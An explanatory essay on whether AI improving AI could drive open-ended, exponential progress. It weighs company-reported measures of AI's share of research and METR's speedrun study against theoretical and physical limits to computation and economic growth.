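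Checking proofs could become a bottleneck if people have to do it. In First Proof, which tests AI on research problems, two or three expert referees read each of 39 submissions. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need between 1,400 and 2,200 referee reports. Formal proofs reduce this work considerably. OpenAI reported that its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 88 hours to find and only 17 more to formalise and verify. With formal proofs, the number of checked theorems could grow with computation, but the number that mathematicians understand would grow much more slowly.

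### Has the loop closed?

New theorems do little by themselves to make computers faster. The loop depends on AI improving AI, and people disagree about when it counts as closed, though by the loosest definition it closed long ago. METR (2026) points out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution of AI to better AI, while others reserve the term for superexponential or fully autonomous growth.

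AI companies have published signs that AI is contributing more to its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing code themselves to copying short snippets from chatbots, and then to using agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it introduced its coding agent, and that each person now produces eight times as much code. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures discoveries. More code may mean more progress, but it may also mean more failed experiments and longer programs.

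Anthropic came closer to measuring research itself in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. This estimate is also self-reported, and it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

But Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because even if AI did a quarter of a project's work instantly, the remaining work could limit the project's speedup to a third.

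In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that, by its own assessment, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. But Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read the trend on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

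OpenAI's researchers use AI much more than before. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from an OpenAI report that shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to Astra. These figures are again self-reported, and they measure an input to research. They suggest that researchers find the agents useful, but they don't show how much faster researchers make discoveries.

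METR compared people and AI more directly by studying the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. From interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model, METR calculated that a 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work and cost about $2,500. Most of the time went into ideas that didn't work.

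At that average rate, each doubling of speed would cost about $175,000. If every doubling cost the same, training speed would grow exponentially with the amount of research. But an average over the whole competition can't show whether later doublings cost more than earlier ones, and METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain.

METR also had six AI models try to improve the program, starting from the highly optimised version of March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. At the average human cost, that would buy a speedup of about 4%. AI agents have made only small contributions so far. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop in this competition, although the competition covers a small part of AI research and the easy improvements had been made before the models started.

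Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They start by crediting Tao and several AI researchers with the observation that agents contribute to frontier research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. If that is right, counting the improvements AI makes can overstate its importance. A robot that picks 80% of the apples may save people much less than 80% of the work if they still need to climb for the rest. Its contribution may also shrink once the lower branches are bare, unless a better robot can reach higher.

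Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become much better at AI research (a narrow capability) without improving equally at other work (broad capabilities). For example, a model could learn to optimise training programs because a computer can measure the result, but make little progress on tasks without a clear score. The loop could then accelerate progress in software efficiency while medicine or engineering advanced at almost the old pace.

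The evidence so far suggests that the feedback loop is growing stronger but is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. In a METR note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, two of the coauthors call their calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how quickly their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data and computation, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Regular reports would make it much easier to tell whether a faster rise in capabilities came from AI's own research or from more staff and chips.

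## Can progress be open-ended in a finite world?

Even a self-sustaining loop could stop if researchers ran out of discoveries to make, or of matter and energy to compute with. People who call progress open-ended may mean that there is always more to learn, that learning can continue forever, or that it can continue forever at an exponential rate.

The last of these claims is much stronger than the others. Suppose there are infinitely many useful results, and a civilisation that never dies finds one every year. Its knowledge grows without limit, but the growth rate falls to 1% a year after a century and 0.01% a year after ten thousand years. To grow exponentially, it would have to find more new results each year than the year before. An endless supply of results doesn't guarantee even this slow growth, since a civilisation may run out of energy.

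### Will there always be more to learn?

The physicist David Deutsch argued in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that problems will never run out. According to a review in *Physics Today*, he holds that every regularity in nature has an explanation, so people fail to solve a problem only because they lack the necessary knowledge. Sivers quotes his conclusion: "We shall always be at the beginning of infinity."

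This argument is about what people can learn, not how fast they can learn it. Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quotes Deutsch's definition of problems as "soluble" if "the right knowledge would solve them". A problem can be soluble in this sense and still take a million years to solve. Deutsch also says that only the laws of physics limit people's ability to transform nature, but those laws may limit how much computation anyone can ever do. In Horgan's interview, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch treats his belief that knowledge is attainable and his expectation that progress will continue as separate kinds of optimism.

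Economists have a more specific reason to expect an endless supply of new ideas. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs. They can form about 10^30 combinations of any size, and each further idea doubles that total. Weitzman concluded that growth depends less on finding potential ideas than on turning them into usable ones.

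Jones, who proposed the standard equation for research, calls such combinations recipes. Each recipe has a random productivity, and research consists of testing recipes to find out how good they are. With N ingredients there are 2^N recipes, so each added ingredient doubles the work of testing them all. If computing capacity doubles every year, researchers can add only about one ingredient a year.

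Even with an endless supply of combinations, the benefit of testing more of them depends on how rare the best recipes are. Suppose their productivity follows an exponential distribution, in which very good recipes are extremely rare. The best of a thousand recipes is then about 7.5 times as good as the average one, and the best of a million about 14.4 times, because the best result grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Now suppose outstanding recipes are more common, so that the chance of finding one at least x times as good as some standard falls as 1/x². A thousand times as many tests then make the best result about 32 times better. Under this power law, exponentially growing computation brings exponential progress.

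### What would make new results interesting?

A supply can also be endless and worthless. Random digits never run out, but nobody learns anything from the millionth one. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a definition that excludes such cases. They imagine a system that produces a series of "artifacts", such as designs or proofs, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

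- **Novelty.** For any fixed t, however far ahead one looks, a later artifact is harder to predict: for every T > t there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability.** Seeing more of the series makes any given future artifact easier to predict: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed. If somebody keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, it always shows something new but fails the learnability condition, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

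Whether progress is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, and a far more intelligent alien might find nothing new in them, but to a student of engineering they are new and learnable. The answer also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles eventually forgets the early ones, and an article on the chain rule is harder to follow for a reader who has forgotten the definition of a derivative. Machines with larger memories might therefore keep learning from such a series long after people had stopped.

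Open-endedness can also be temporary. AdA is an AI agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. It showed new abilities for about a month of training before novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

A system can meet this definition of open-endedness forever without progressing quickly. Suppose the expected error in predicting artifact T, after seeing the artifacts up to t, is ℓ(t, T) = 2 − 2^(−(T − t)). Later artifacts are always harder to predict, and seeing more earlier artifacts always reduces the error, so both conditions hold. But the error never exceeds 2, and the definition doesn't specify whether the next artifact arrives in a second or a century.

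### Do intelligence and progress have a ceiling?

Progress might also end because researchers become as good as possible. Hutter begins with a world that consists only of noughts and crosses. A player who never loses can't get any better, even with a faster computer. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to examine every line of play to the end of the game, but that takes far too much computation. Players can therefore keep improving without ever playing perfectly. He thinks even a computer made from all the matter in the universe would probably not be enough to play Go perfectly.

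Hutter is unsure which of these games the real world resembles. The world is much richer than chess, perhaps without limit, yet his own measure of intelligence has a maximum. That maximum would limit how well a mind can use its information, but not how much it can learn. He points out that minds at the maximum could still differ in speed and in the information available to them. They could keep making discoveries, but the growth of knowledge would then depend on computation and observation, not on further gains in intelligence.

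The physicist Theodore Modis expects a ceiling for a different reason, which is that growth in nature often follows an S-curve. The standard version is

dx/dt = gx(1 − x/K)

where K is the ceiling and g the initial growth rate. Growth is almost exponential at first and slows as x approaches K. At 1% of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is only 1% below its initial value, and at 10% it is 10% below. Early data therefore reveal very little about where the ceiling is.

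In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reviews a forecast he first made in 2002. He had collected 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and assumed they were equally important. He assigned more complexity to a milestone the sooner the next one followed. An S-curve and an exponential fitted these values about equally well, except that the exponential was too high for the latest one. The exponential predicted further milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis has seen none comparable to the Internet or nuclear energy. The S-curve predicts the next two in about 2033 and 2078.

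In his exponential, complexity grows by a constant factor per milestone, not per year as the word usually implies, so each wait between milestones is less than half as long as the one before. If the pattern had continued, infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2022. Their absence is evidence against a finite-time singularity in the early 2020s, but not against steady exponential growth.

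The S-curve also depends heavily on what counts as a milestone. Modis suggests that achievements in AI, robotics and other fields could together make up the milestone expected in 2033. But an AI milestone dated to the early 2020s would fall about midway between the two curves' forecasts for the next milestone and support neither curve.

### How fast can a kilogram compute?

Physics gives a firmer ceiling than historical curves do. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculates how fast one kilogram of matter could compute. By the laws of quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most

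2E/πħ operations per second

If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer could be used as energy, it would have about 9 × 10^16 joules (from E = mc²) and could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing that energy among more processors would make each one slower and leave the total rate unchanged.

Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Its memory would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. He estimates a limit of about 10^40 operations per second for ordinary matter with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the ultimate machine's maximum speed by a factor of a thousand if it computes in parallel, and a billion if it computes one step at a time.

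Heat is a more immediate problem. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. If a computer made of ordinary matter erased one bit in each of its 10^40 operations per second, it would need more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Computers can avoid most of this energy use in principle. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps, which keep enough information to recover the previous state and so need not erase anything. But real computers make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits. Lloyd calculates that his ultimate machine would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, the machine would need about as much power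 as the Sun produces.

To see how far away these limits are, suppose a current AI chip with its packaging weighs one kilogram and performs 10^15 operations per second.

| Limit for one kilogram | Operations per second | Doublings left | At one doubling every two years | At one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter | 10^40 | 83 | 166 years | 6.9 years |
| Lloyd's bound, lowered by gravity (parallel) | 5.4 × 10^47 | 109 | 217 years | 9.1 years |
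| Lloyd's bound | 5.4 × 10^50 | 119 | 237 years | 9.9 years |

If the chip were ten times faster, it would be 115 doublings from Lloyd's bound instead of 119. The comparison also overstates how many doublings remain, because Lloyd counts elementary logical steps and each of the chip's operations takes many of them. If an operation takes a thousand steps, the number falls by another ten. Even large errors in these assumptions change the number of doublings only slightly.

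The time left before exponential growth ends depends much more on the pace of growth. A civilisation that doubles its computing speed every month, if the minimum generation time allows it, reaches Lloyd's bound 24 times sooner than one that doubles it every two years.

### What happens when growth has to move outwards?

Once computers can't be improved any further, their owners can still turn more matter into computers. Hutter calls this the outward explosion, and calls the improvement of the computers themselves the inward explosion. The outward explosion can continue until all the accessible matter is in use.

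Using more matter adds only about 77 doublings. Going from ten million one-kilogram chips to a computer with the mass of Earth takes 59, and using the rest of the Solar System, whose mass is almost all in the Sun, takes another 18. At one doubling a month, improving the chips to Lloyd's bound and then using all this matter would take about 16 years. The next doubling would require another star, and the nearest is more than four light-years away.

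From then on, the speed of light limits growth. After t years of expansion, a civilisation can have travelled at most t light-years from its origin. If matter is spread evenly, the amount within that distance grows as t³. Doubling that amount requires a radius 26% larger, so the next doubling takes 26 years after a century of expansion and 2,600 years after ten thousand years. The annual growth rate is 3/t, or 3% after a century and 0.03% after ten thousand years.

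If computing speed V grows as t³, cumulative computation C grows as t⁴. Knowledge proportional to C also grows as t⁴, and knowledge proportional to the square root of C grows as t². Both rise without limit as long as the expansion continues, but neither grows exponentially. Better algorithms don't change this in the long run, because recording a new result takes at least one operation, so the number of results can't exceed the number of operations.

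The expansion can't continue for ever either, because the universe itself is expanding at an accelerating rate. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagine sending machines out in all directions at nearly the speed of light to convert matter into radiation and beam it home. If the machines reach a distance R, measured at today's scale, the energy they can send back is proportional to

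R³ (1 − HR/c)³

where H is the rate at which the universe expands. For small R, this is the cubic growth just described. But distant matter recedes, the energy sent back weakens on the way, and the total stops growing at R = c/2H, or about seven billion light-years. Anything sent back from further away would never arrive.

### Could a civilisation compute for ever?

The total energy available is therefore finite, at about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Whether it could still support endless computation depends on how little energy each step can use.

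*The Beginning and the End* (2013) discusses the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal for how a civilisation could live for ever on a finite supply of energy, along with the objections to it. The proposal relies on the fact that erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. Suppose the civilisation performs the same number of operations in every period but halves its temperature each time, and hibernates for longer and longer to get rid of its heat. If the first period uses one unit of energy, all the periods together use 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 units, but the number of operations is infinite. Even if this worked, knowledge would not grow exponentially, because the calculations would become less and less frequent.

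In an accelerating universe, however, there is a lowest natural temperature, about 3 × 10^(−30) degrees above absolute zero. Below it, a computer would have to use energy for cooling, so the energy needed to erase a bit can't keep falling. Krauss and Starkman divide the available energy by this minimum energy per bit and find that nobody could ever process more than about 1.35 × 10^120 bits at one location. A network of computers spread over the universe would do no better, since each would have only a limited time before it lost contact.

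That total is about 399 doublings of a single bit. At one doubling every 18 months, these would take about 600 years, the longest that Krauss and Starkman think Moore's law could last for any civilisation. The same limit means that endless combinations of ideas are not enough, because they could not all be tested. Even if testing a recipe took only one bit of processing, all the computation in the future of the universe could test every combination from a set of at most 399 ingredients.

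*Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, an earlier paper by Krauss and Starkman, leaves open one possible escape, computation that uses almost no energy. Reversible computers might allow this, but new observations and corrected errors still take up memory. A computer with a fixed memory must eventually erase something to make room or return to an earlier state, so it could keep running after it can no longer learn.

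These conclusions assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating as it does now. If it doesn't, endless learning may be possible, but exponential growth would still conflict with the speed-of-light limit.

### How soon must growth slow down?

In *The future of growth*, Vinding (2017) collects limits like these to argue that growth rates must fall to nearly zero soon, at least on a cosmic timescale. For energy, he uses calculations by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumes that consumption grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. At that rate, meeting demand with solar power would require covering all of Earth's land with panels in less than 350 years. Consumption would match the Sun's output in about 1,350 years and the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy in about 2,500.

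For the economy, he uses a calculation by Hanson. If world output keeps doubling every 15 years, then in 3,000 years each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy as large as one person's today. Hanson thinks a faster growth mode may come next, with output doubling every 15 days. At that rate, the same 200 doublings would take about eight years.

One objection is that value depends on how people arrange matter, not on how much of it they have, and the number of possible arrangements is enormous, as Weitzman's combinations show. Vinding replies that people pay for actual songs and machines, not possible ones, and that making or sending anything takes energy. His reply seems right for an economy that has to keep producing and delivering things, although a fixed amount of energy could still support much more valuable products than it does today. He can't rule out faster-than-light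 travel or other unknown physics, but notes that the true limits could equally be much lower than current estimates.

Vinding sees a real possibility that the fastest growth is already over. World output grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and by about 3% a year after output had doubled three times, a slowdown that also appears in Christiano's list of doubling times. The slowdown is weak evidence about an economy in which machines do the research, because people did most of the research throughout that period.

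We can also infer little about the next few decades from a distant limit. Hutter points out that today's computers are so far from the limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would still produce a vastly different world. Even if engineering problems stopped progress at a trillionth of Lloyd's bound, a one-kilogram computer would be about 5 × 10^23 times faster than the chip assumed above. At one doubling a month, computers would reach that speed in less than seven years.
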